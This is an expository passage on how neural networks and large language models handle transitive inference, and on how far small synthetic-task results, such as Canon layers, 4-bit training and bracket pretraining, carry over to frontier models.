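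How well the learner generalizes depends on the balance between scores and pair features. Lippl and colleagues describe this balance with the conjunctivity factor, which is 0 if the network represents only separate items and 1 if it represents only whole pairs. The example has a factor of one third. According to Cheng and Lippl, typical values for networks with one hidden layer range from 0 to about 0.3, and a common type has a value of about 0.15. Repeating the calculation with other values gives these margins, with every trained pair at 1.

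| Conjunctivity factor | B over D | B over F |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (items only) | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.15 | 0.62 | 1.24 |
| 0.33 (the example) | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| 1 (pairs only) | 0 | 0 |

At 0.15, the learner is more certain about B and F, which it has never seen together, than about any pair it was trained on. This resembles the behaviour of the macaques that chose almost perfectly between distant items but still made errors on neighbours.

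Ferrera, Lippl and colleagues (2026), in *Transitive reasoning as linear classification*, reached a similar result with an even simpler method, least-squares estimation, which finds the weights that minimize the squared error. The method assumes nothing about order or transitivity, but it also generalizes to new pairs and shows the distance effect. When applied to single items, the trained classifier ranked them in the right order.

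Lippl and colleagues found that networks in the "rich regime", where training substantially changes their internal features, generalized poorly on transitive inference, although the same regime improves generalization on many other tasks. These networks also keep their weights small, but across more than one layer, and the solution with the smallest weights then encodes the pairs locally and does not generalize transitively. Failing the task is therefore not a sign that a network has less capacity for abstraction.

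### When the order is in the weights

Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, examined whether transformers generalize the same way from an order learned during training as from one given in the input. They used transformers with two attention layers, and the items were seven images of handwritten characters. In the in-weights learning version, the order stayed fixed throughout training, and the network trained only on neighbouring pairs. Each input also contained unrelated pairs with random labels, which gave no information about the order.

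The model then chose correctly more often than chance at every distance and showed both the distance effect and the end-item effect. It had no clear advantage on trained pairs. The main direction in which its internal activity varied across pairs accounted for about 41% of the variation and arranged the pairs by their signed distance, with AG at one extreme and GA at the other. Subtracting one item's score from the other's would produce this arrangement, but Geerts and colleagues did not test whether changing the activity along this direction would change the answers.

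### When the order is in the context

The version with in-context learning drew a new order for every input. The network saw all the neighbouring pairs with their labels and then had to judge one of those pairs again. It had to use the context, because an order stored in its weights would have been wrong for the next input. After about 12,000 training steps, its accuracy on neighbouring pairs rose abruptly to a high level, but it performed at chance on new pairs without an end item.

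The network had learned to match and copy. Given the pair BC, it found BC in the context and copied the label. It could not do this for BD, which was not in the context. It succeeded on pairs with an end item, because an item that appears only on the winning side is easy to recognize as the top of the list. Geerts and colleagues found the attention heads that did the matching (a head is one of several parallel attention units in each layer). When they left only one of these heads active, along with another head that the network needed, accuracy depended on how strongly the matching head focused on the matching pair.

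As with two-step chains of facts, the network had all the necessary information but did not combine it. Copying was enough to answer every training question, and two changes to the training made the network generalize, so the failure does not show that the architecture is incapable of combining the information.

The more direct change was to include non-adjacent pairs among the training questions. The network then learned to judge such pairs in new orders, without showing a distance effect. This shows that it had learned a procedure it could apply to new material. But it had practised the kind of question used in the test, so the experiment provides little evidence of what it would infer without such practice.

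For the other change, Geerts and colleagues first trained the network on linear regression, a task that contains no orderings. The network had to infer weights W from examples of the rule f(x) = Wx and apply them to a new input. Without further training, it then made transitive inferences from neighbouring pairs in the context and showed the distance and end-item effects. It lacked the attention heads that matched and copied.

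The theory of additive scores may explain why this worked. Each input in the ordering task places the features of two items side by side, and any linear function of such an input is a sum of one number for the first item and one for the second. Practice with linear rules therefore biased the network toward additive solutions, which produced transitive choices. The experiment shows how experience with one problem can supply the bias needed for another, but the network may have learned nothing about order itself.

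The original failure in context and the success after training on linear regression both held across ten random seeds. These results limit what researchers can conclude from a failure in context, because the same architecture failed or succeeded depending on its earlier training, which is unknown for most large models.

### Opposite distance effects

Geerts and colleagues' networks had to answer immediately. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that could also write out intermediate steps. The paper distinguishes a geometric strategy, in which a learner stores the items in order and compares their positions, from an algebraic strategy, in which it goes through the given relations one at a time until it has linked the two items being compared.

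The strategies predict opposite distance effects. Suppose the stored positions are one unit apart and each is subject to random error with a standard deviation of σ. The chance of a correct answer at distance d is then

Φ(d / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an error of 2 units, this gives 76% at distance 2 and 98% at distance 6. Now suppose that a learner who works step by step uses each relation correctly with probability q, and guesses if any step goes wrong. Its accuracy is

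(1 + q^d) / 2.

If q is 0.95, accuracy falls from 95% at distance 2 to 87% at distance 6.

Russin and colleagues trained four-layer transformers from scratch on many ordering problems with written solutions, and then on neighbouring pairs from one fixed order of seven items. They tested the network on this familiar order without any useful context. In another test, they gave it a new order in the context and let it write out its steps. Accuracy rose with the distance between items in the familiar order and fell with distance in the new one. The tests left out the two end items of every order, so those items could not have produced either pattern.

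The reverse effect was partly built into these networks, because they were trained to solve new problems step by step. The experiment shows that one network can contain both strategies, but not that a network would discover the algebraic one without written examples.

Forty people showed the same two patterns. They learned from feedback which of seven pictured objects some aliens preferred, then answered questions about those objects and about new ones whose relations were shown on screen. They answered more slowly as distance increased for the new objects, but their response time did not depend reliably on distance for the familiar ones. However, the instructions had included practice on problems with several steps, and the experiment excluded 11 of the 65 people recruited because they failed the comprehension checks. The results therefore show what people do when they understand the step-by-step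 method, but do not measure how many would use it unprompted.

### Two separate mechanisms

Distance effects are indirect evidence about a strategy, so Russin and colleagues also intervened on their trained networks. Erasing the direction in the internal activity that encoded the familiar order greatly reduced accuracy on direct questions about that order but left answers reached through written steps largely intact. Disabling two attention heads that read the relations in the context had the opposite effect. The results were the same in a large language model, Qwen3-32B, when the researchers erased the corresponding direction or disabled 32 of its 4,096 attention heads.

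The two strategies can conflict. When the context reversed an order the small networks had learned well, their immediate answers tended to follow the old order. Writing out steps gradually corrected these answers, and distant pairs needed more steps. People showed a related pattern when they read statements about the weights of nine animals. Accuracy rose with distance among the 49 who read true statements and fell among the 50 whose statements followed a shuffled order.

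The strategy a network acquired depended on its training data. Russin and colleagues trained networks on 100 orders of the same items and varied how often each order appeared, giving the order ranked m a probability proportional to m⁻ˢ. The networks did better with new orders in the context when all the orders were equally common, and better with familiar orders when a few dominated. They did well on both tests when s was between 2 and 4, where the most common order made up about 61% to 92% of the training data.

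This helps connect the small networks with the animals. An animal that spends weeks on a single order has good reason to store that order and little opportunity to learn a method for solving new ones. Russin and colleagues know of no nonhuman animal that shows the reverse distance effect. But the usual experiments train each order over many trials and rarely present all the relations at once, so they give animals little chance to show it.

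### Tests on large language models

Russin and colleagues tested 22 open-weight language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They used real-world facts for the familiar orders, such as which of two countries has the larger population. To test new orders, they listed ten statements about the heights of invented people and asked about pairs in the middle of the order. In 15 of the 18 models in this comparison, accuracy rose with the distance between the two items for familiar orders and fell for new ones. In a separate analysis of 19 models, 18 needed longer written reasoning for more distant pairs.

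The results for the familiar orders are weaker evidence of transitive inference than those for the networks trained from scratch. A model may have read the populations of both countries, or a sentence comparing them, and then it doesn't need to infer the order from neighbouring pairs. Countries far apart in the ranking also tend to have very different populations, so the distance effect shows that the model finds large differences easier to judge, but not how it learned the order.

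The reverse effect can also arise without step-by-step reasoning, because neighbouring pairs appear in the context and can be copied. A model that copied these answers and guessed on everything else would score 100% at distance 1 and 50% at every other distance, so its average trend would be downward. A decline from distance 2 onwards would be better evidence of step-by-step reasoning. The longer reasoning needed for distant pairs supports that account more directly, because a model that only copied would not benefit from the extra reasoning.

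Russin and colleagues report that earlier work by Rane and colleagues (2025), which used principles from animal cognition research to evaluate language models, did find the classic distance effect when the order was in the context. End items may explain the disagreement, because a model that recognizes only the top and bottom of a list will do better on distant pairs, as the earlier calculation shows. A model could also build a temporary order from the context and compare positions within it, as Geerts and colleagues' network did after practising linear regression. At least two methods other than step-by-step deduction could therefore produce the classic effect in context.

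Geerts and colleagues tested large models too, including versions of Gemini, Gemma and GPT-5. They turned off written reasoning or reduced it to the lowest setting, and asked about orderings of 20 items that agreed or conflicted with common knowledge. The models were more accurate when the ordering agreed with common knowledge. That advantage may come from recalling the answer, since a model can answer that a whale is larger than a goldfish without any premises.

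The researchers then added a hint to the prompt, telling the model to imagine the items either on a number line or on a circle. The number line led to higher accuracy in every model except the smallest, Gemma 1B. The difference was largest for orders that conflicted with common knowledge, where the models had to rely on the context. Geerts and colleagues connect this to their small networks, in which a linear representation supported transitive inference. The comparison is only suggestive, because they did not examine the large models' internal activity. The circle may also have confused the models, because an order from smallest to largest does not fit naturally on a circle.

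### What the task can diagnose

Success on B and D shows that a learner has done more than store the trained pairs. It counts as abstraction under the operational definition used for the other tasks, because the response extends to items never seen together. But additive scores are enough to produce this success, so it is not evidence of logical reasoning in an animal or a network. It may not even show a general ability to handle relations, because the scores apply only to items the learner has already ranked.

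Transitive equivalence is a different kind of transitivity that demands more of the learner. If A belongs with B, and B belongs with C, then A belongs with C. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) shows that additive scores cannot solve this task. Suppose there are two groups, and the output is a score for the first item plus a score for the second. The output should be positive when both items come from group 1 and when both come from group 2, so these two outputs must have a positive sum. It should be negative for the two mixed pairs, so those outputs must have a negative sum. But both sums contain the same four scores, so they are equal and cannot have opposite signs.

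In that study, networks with fixed internal features failed on equivalence and networks in the rich regime succeeded, the reverse of what Lippl and colleagues found for orders. Researchers who used only one of the two tasks could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which networks can abstract, depending on the task they chose.

Cheng and Lippl made the ordering task more informative by adding an exception. In their main version, a learner trains on the neighbouring pairs of nine items, A to I, and also learns that F beats D, although D beats E and E beats F. C should still beat G, because the relations lead from C through D, E and F to G, and no chain leads back. A learner that reasons step by step would get this right. A learner that relies only on item scores would also prefer C to G, but it could not store the exception. A learner that combines item scores with pair features can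 store it, but the exception then distorts the scores. If item and pair features are equally strong, as in the earlier example, C and G get the same score. If the pair features are stronger, the learner wrongly prefers G.

Cheng and Lippl fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models with between 1 billion and 4 billion weights on such orders, using sports teams and poker hands as items. The models generally judged new pairs correctly when both items were on the same side of the exception. When the items were on opposite sides, their answers were inconsistent, and some were systematically wrong. When the researchers adjusted only the final layer of one Qwen model and allowed its weights to change less and less, it eventually chose G over C, as the theory predicts. This suggests that the model relied on something like item scores, which the exception distorted, because step-by-step reasoning over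 the same relations would not have led to this error.

Another useful test joins two orders. A learner first acquires them separately and then sees a single pair that connects the bottom item of one to the top item of the other. It should then rank every item in the first order above every item in the second. *An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly* describes networks that practised learning many different orders. Training produced two strategies, and only one could join two orders. Both performed well on ordinary lists, so the standard test of B against D does not distinguish them.

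## How far small-model results hold for frontier models

Most of the trained-from-scratch networks described in the preceding sections have fewer than a billion weights and learned from one narrow kind of material. Frontier models are far larger and learn from a broad mixture of text. They then go through further training and can write out their reasoning or use tools such as a program interpreter. Any of these differences could make a small network a poor guide to how a frontier model behaves.

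Like the small models, frontier language models are mostly transformers, and they begin by learning to predict the next token. A result that follows from the architecture or the training objective should therefore hold in larger models. But a small experiment rarely shows whether its result follows from these or from limits that don't apply to a frontier model, such as too few weights or too little variety in the training data.

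### Differences that could change the result

Scale is most likely to remove failures that come from limited capacity. Tong and colleagues' one-layer transformer handled longer chains when it was wider. But greater capacity also makes memorization easier, so a large network may store the answers to a task that a small one can solve only by finding a rule. Scale alone does not remove every failure, since even GPT-3 showed the reversal curse.

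Broad training data can include kinds of examples that a designed corpus leaves out. Ordinary text states some facts in both orders and uses many well-known facts as the second step of an argument. A large model may therefore reverse and combine those facts where a small network could not, but still fail with rare ones. Broad data also makes successes harder to interpret, because a test item that was absent from the small network's training data may be present in the large model's.

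Later training, such as fine-tuning on example answers, adjustment to people's ratings, or reinforcement learning that rewards correct solutions, could turn a small network's failure into a success if the model already has the necessary parts. LittleLearner, which was limited to elementary school material, gained little above Grade 5 from such training. In Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu recalls an experiment in which light fine-tuning did not teach a model to correct errors after it had learned only from error-free solutions to maths problems. Fine-tuning all its weights worked only if it lasted about as long as the original training. Allen-Zhu also cites evidence that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens solutions a model can already find, although prolonged training may add new ones. Later training can also create failures, for instance if a model learns to withhold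 information about individuals.

Models would avoid many of the failures with stored facts if they wrote out their reasoning. Pengmei and colleagues' transformers, for instance, could combine two facts about held-out entities only if they wrote out the steps first. Writing out the steps helps less when a problem needs so many that the model loses track of them or never finishes.

Tools matter most for exact procedures. Transformers could not judge whether a long string contained an odd or even number of 1s, but a model that can run a one-line program can get this right at any length. Because the model and the program produce the answer together, a correct answer does not show that the weights contain a rule that works at every length.

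A small network and a frontier model usually differ in all these ways at once. The most useful studies vary one or two of these factors and control the rest.

### Invented people in ordinary web text

The corpus described earlier contained little besides invented biographies, so broader data might have changed what the networks learned. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) placed biographies of 20,000 invented people among educational web pages. They divided the people into nine equal groups, whose biographies appeared once, twice, four times and so on up to 256 times. This let them count every exposure to a fact, even though the biographies made up only 72 million of the corpus's one billion tokens.

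Their question was practical. Developers can save computing time by using 4-bit numbers in training instead of the usual 16-bit ones, and they mostly judge the result by its average prediction error. Lu and Zhang measured how many more exposures a 4-bit network needs to recall the same facts:

m = 2^Δ, where Δ is the average of log₂ x₄(ℓ) − log₂ x₁₆(ℓ).

Here x₄(ℓ) and x₁₆(ℓ) are the numbers of exposures the two networks need to reach recall level ℓ, and the average covers levels from 20% to 80%. If one network needs 20 exposures at every level and the other needs 30, m is 1.5.

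With biographies alone, m was 1.32 (95% interval 1.16 to 1.50). In web text it was 1.52 (1.35 to 1.71). Part of the difference came from using 4-bit arithmetic during the test. When Lu and Zhang trained with 4 bits but tested with 16, m was 1.26 with biographies alone and 1.30 in web text. Average prediction error rose by only 0.5% with biographies alone and 2% in web text, but it is a poor guide to rare facts because frequent ones dominate it. In the biographies-only corpus, about half of all biographies described people from the most frequent group, whose facts both networks had learned.

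Other findings carried over less well. In web text, the networks rarely learned facts they had seen eight times or fewer, while with biographies alone the 4-bit network had almost caught up on facts seen 32 times or more. A published method for improving 4-bit training removed 42% of the extra exposures (on a logarithmic scale) with biographies alone and an estimated 12% in web text. The interval for the web-text estimate was wide enough that the method may have helped as much as it did with biographies alone, or made things worse. The main effect had the same direction in web text, but its size and the value of the method are less certain.

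This experiment broadened the data but kept the network small, at 42.5 million weights. Berglund and colleagues and Balesni and colleagues taught invented facts to much larger models, but only by fine-tuning, and the models' earlier training was unknown. Facts learned this late may behave differently, because fine-tuning a network on new people quickly damages what it knows about the old ones. A stronger test would include the invented people in a large model's initial training. Their biographies, at 72 million tokens, would make up only 0.007% of a trillion-token corpus.

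Some evidence at larger scale also suggests that rewording makes facts easier to learn, as it did with the biographies. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC corpus combines filtered web pages with versions rewritten by a language model. According to *Physics of Language Models*, Nvidia reports that models with 8 billion weights trained on this corpus scored 3 and 7 points higher on a set of standard tests than models trained on two corpora without rewriting. The corpora also differ in their filtering, so rewording may account for only part of the gain.

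### From synthetic tasks to full-scale training

Architecture offers a cleaner test, because a researcher can add one component to a large model and leave everything else alone. In Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu used synthetic tasks to compare architectures and arrived at a small addition called a Canon layer. A transformer normally uses attention to move information between tokens, even when a token needs only the one before it. A Canon layer passes this local information on directly:

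h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀hₜ + w₁hₜ₋₁ + w₂hₜ₋₂ + w₃hₜ₋₃,

where hₜ is the network's activity at token t and the weights w₀ to w₃ are learned separately for each component of that activity. The layers add at most 0.15% to a transformer's weights.

Canon layers clearly helped on the synthetic tasks in networks with fewer than 100 million weights. Part 4.2 tested them on Nemotron-CC with transformers of up to 8 billion weights. The table gives the average score on 13 standard tests of knowledge and common sense. The last column shows how much less text the model with Canon layers needed to match the final score of the model without them on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge and problem solving.

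| Weights | Training tokens | Without Canon | With Canon | Text saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 1 trillion | 57.7 | 58.9 | 25% |
| 1.3 billion | 2 trillion | 57.7 | 58.7 | 37% |
| 3 billion | 1 trillion | 62.3 | 63.8 | 32% |
| 8 billion | 1 trillion | 66.9 | 67.7 | 28% |

Allen-Zhu trained each model at two learning rates, and in every row of the table the worse run with Canon layers beat the better run without them. The models with Canon layers also used a reduced form of position encoding, so the results show the combined effect of both changes. All the runs used the same random seed.

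An earlier test with 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, a scale that universities can afford, had shown almost no benefit because the gain was smaller than the differences between random seeds. A medium-scale experiment can therefore be too noisy to show a benefit even when the synthetic result does transfer. In this case, the small synthetic tasks predicted the later result better than the medium-scale test did.

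The synthetic tasks had also revealed a weakness in linear models, which compress all earlier text into a memory of fixed size. With 8 billion parameters, these models matched transformers on the standard tests. But when Allen-Zhu stated five people's birth years among 2,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked for one of the years, the best linear model was right 68% of the time, compared with more than 97% for the transformers.

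Results were less encouraging on a harder question. Allen-Zhu stated three people's birth years, added that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of one of the others. Guessing would score 33%. Transformers with 8 billion weights scored about 50%, and every other model scored within five percentage points of guessing, although the whole problem was only about 100 tokens long. In the published version, the models had to give the year without first writing out the link between the two people.

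Small networks can learn to follow such links almost perfectly if their training includes examples. A small transformer with Canon layers did so on a synthetic task, as did the three-layer transformer that Guo and colleagues trained. A high score on a synthetic task shows how readily the architecture learns the skill from suitable examples, but it does not predict that a larger model will have the same skill after training on web pages. Allen-Zhu therefore recommends adding reasoning examples early in training. The models in this test had no later training, and frontier models may have trained on far more examples of this kind.

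The main weakness of this evidence is that Allen-Zhu both made the prediction and ran the test. Two much larger open models, Inkling and Marin 535B-A23B, have since been built with similar short connections between neighbouring tokens. Their developers evidently thought the idea worthwhile, but adoption alone doesn't show how the models would have performed without these connections.

### Brackets before English

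Formal languages have so far served to test what a network can learn, but Hu, Petty and colleagues, in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, used them to prepare networks for English. They trained transformers briefly on strings of brackets and then on ordinary web text, keeping all the weights. This preparation would be useless if what a network learned from a synthetic corpus disappeared once it trained on real language.

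Hu and colleagues trained models with 160 million weights on one of four formal languages before training them on English. The language that most improved prediction of English had 64 types of bracket, each of which had to close, though pairs could cross, as in "([)]". It helped more than the same amount of additional English. Strictly nested brackets helped nearly as much as crossing ones. The copy language did not improve prediction, and random strings made it worse, so extra training alone does not explain the benefit.

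The savings take the cost of the preparation into account. Suppose a network needs 10,000 training steps on English to reach a certain error, but only 6,000 after 500 steps on brackets. The saving is

1 − (6,000 + 500) / 10,000 = 35%.

In the largest experiment, a model with a billion weights reached the same error with 33% fewer tokens and did better on tests of grammar. Attention heads that had developed during training on brackets remained important for the model's grammatical judgements. To process words, the model evidently reused some of its mechanisms for tracking which symbols belong together.

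The experiment used about 1.6 billion tokens of English, or fewer than two tokens per weight, compared with 125 per weight for Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-weight models. More English might teach the same structure without any preparation, so the saving from preparation could shrink in a full training run. The experiment also does not show that a network's failures with formal languages predict its failures with English. Crossing brackets helped more efficiently than nested ones, as Hu and colleagues had expected, because transformers can learn crossing brackets in a way that extends to longer strings. But the two did about equally well on most measures, so the results only modestly support this explanation.

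### Searching the training text

When a large model's training corpus is open, researchers can trace an answer back to text that might have produced it. This gives them some of the knowledge they would have if they had designed the corpus themselves.

The simplest method is to search the training data for the words of the answer. If a model correctly names the birthplace of someone's doctor and a training document contains a sentence stating that answer, the model did not need to combine two facts. Finding no match is weaker evidence that the model had to combine them, because a document could give the same answer in other words, in a table or in another language.

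Influence functions estimate each training example's effect on a model's output, and they can find relevant documents that share no phrase with the answer. Suppose a model solves 20 problems about the slope of a line. If a different document matters for each problem and contains its answer, the model is probably recalling the answers. If the same documents matter for all 20 and explain how to calculate a slope, the model has probably learned a procedure from them. It may still be able to apply that procedure only to problems that look like the worked examples, so researchers also need a transfer test.

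Outside researchers can use these methods only on models whose developers release both the weights and the training data, which excludes most frontier models. Allen-Zhu has released the 16 transformers from the Canon comparison, which were trained on a public corpus. Researchers could therefore check how often that corpus contains chains like the birth-year question, and whether the models do better on more common kinds of chain.

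### Is written reasoning a mirage?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (August 2025), Zhao, Tan and colleagues drew broad conclusions about language models from very small ones. They trained transformers from scratch to transform strings of four letters and write out each step. The two main operations were moving every letter 13 places along the alphabet and moving the last letter to the front. Applied in that order, they turn ABCD into NOPQ and then QNOP. The standard network had four layers and represented each symbol with only 32 numbers.

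The network was always right on familiar combinations of operations, but it produced a correct chain 1% of the time or less on new combinations of the same operations. Sometimes it wrote the correct intermediate step and then a wrong answer, because it followed the most similar sequence from training. When the new combination was a familiar pair in reverse order, it could write the wrong intermediate step and still give the right answer, because the order of these two operations does not change the result (ABCD becomes DABC and then QNOP). With a third operation, for which the order did matter, it failed completely on reversed pairs.

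The network also failed with strings of two, three, five or six letters. Zhao and colleagues concluded that written reasoning reproduces patterns from the training data and is "a brittle mirage" outside them. The abstract of the ACL Anthology version opens more neutrally, with a proposal to explain when and why written reasoning succeeds or fails.

They support the claim with a mathematical bound on the error in a test:

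test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n),

where B is the largest possible error, n the number of training examples, δ the accepted risk that the bound fails, and Δ the distance between the training and test distributions, from 0 to 1. This is an upper limit, so it does not imply that error must grow with distance. In a transfer test, no test case occurs in training, which makes Δ equal to 1. The limit is then at least 2B, twice the largest possible error, and it allows anything from perfect generalization to complete failure.

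In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the software engineer and blogger Goedecke argued that a model with about 600,000 weights is too small to show how large models reason. He also pointed out that the task requires only a fixed calculation, whereas reasoning models consider alternatives and try another approach when one fails. Finally, he objected that the paper did not compare the models with people, who also reason badly on unfamiliar problems.

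Zhao and colleagues partly answer the first objection in the current version of their paper. They report similar failures in networks of up to 3 billion weights trained from scratch, and in two existing models after fine-tuning. Both existing models were perfect on familiar combinations, but on new ones Llama 3 8B was right 8.5% of the time and Qwen3 14B 0.01%. However, fine-tuning on one narrow format can teach a model to produce that format whatever the question. Explaining the operations in the prompt, without fine-tuning, would be a better test of what these models can do.

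The design of the corpus is a more serious problem than the size of the networks. Two operations in two steps allow only four combinations, so a network can learn each one separately without learning a general way of combining operations. Every string in the length experiment had four letters, so the rule "always write four letters" fitted the training data as well as any other. Small transformers do better with more varied material, as Pengmei and colleagues' models did when they wrote out the steps for held-out entities, so results from small networks count both for and against the general claim.

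Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on a few examples of a missing combination quickly restored performance. They interpret this as a slight widening of the range of familiar patterns. It could equally mean that the network already had both operations and needed only a little practice to connect them, as seems to be the case with unpractised facts. Researchers could decide between these readings by fine-tuning on some missing combinations and testing the network on others.

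Checks on larger models are sparse and already out of date. Zhao and colleagues open with a Gemini model that correctly explained why 1776 was a leap year but then answered that the United States was founded in a normal year. In an informal check for The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*, a reporter found that GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the question correctly, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash made a mistake without showing any reasoning. Right or wrong, answers to one question about a famous date are weak evidence of whether small-model results hold for larger models.

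*A knockout blow for LLMs*, a sceptical article in Communications of the ACM, cited an Apple study in which the reasoning models of mid-2025 failed on classic puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs between pegs. That puzzle is a poor test of whether a model knows the rule. Ten discs require 1,023 moves, so a model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time would finish without an error in only 36% of attempts. A model with access to a program interpreter could write a short program to generate all the moves. A test closer to Zhao and colleagues' experiment would give a current model several invented operations and ask for combinations it has not seen, with and without tools.

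### Which claims travel best

Existence proofs are the safest small-model results to apply to frontier models. If an ordinary transformer learns to recombine words without built-in rules, or a convolutional network that starts from random weights learns to judge whether items are the same, then the claim that such networks need special mechanisms is false at any size. Neither result shows that a particular frontier model has learned the same thing. An existence proof is also stronger when a network learned the solution in training than when a mathematician only showed that suitable weights exist.

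The direction of training-data effects is the next most likely result to carry over to frontier models. Varied wording helped networks use facts about invented people, and larger models trained on reworded text also did better. Training in 4-bit precision required extra exposures both with biographies alone and in web text. The size of such effects depends on the rest of the corpus, so a figure like "five biographies per person" does not apply directly to a frontier model.

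Mechanisms found in small models only sometimes carry over to larger ones. Zucchet and colleagues found the same three phases of learning in networks of different sizes, including recurrent ones. They also cite earlier work in which small networks trained on invented biographies stored and used facts much as large language models do. Russin and colleagues could separately disable stored and step-by-step ordering in Qwen3-32B, as they had in their small transformers. However, small networks and the larger models in Shi's study both failed to combine two facts, but for different reasons. Researchers can therefore use a mechanism found in a small network to decide where to look in a large one, but they still have to intervene there to check that it works the same way.

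Small-model findings about what transformers cannot do are the least likely to hold for frontier models, because more varied training, written steps or a tool can remove the limit. Some limits persist, such as the near-chance answers to the birth-year question, but even that result applies only to direct answers from models without later training. A claim that transformers cannot do something helps predict a frontier model's behaviour only if it specifies what training the network had and how it was allowed to answer.
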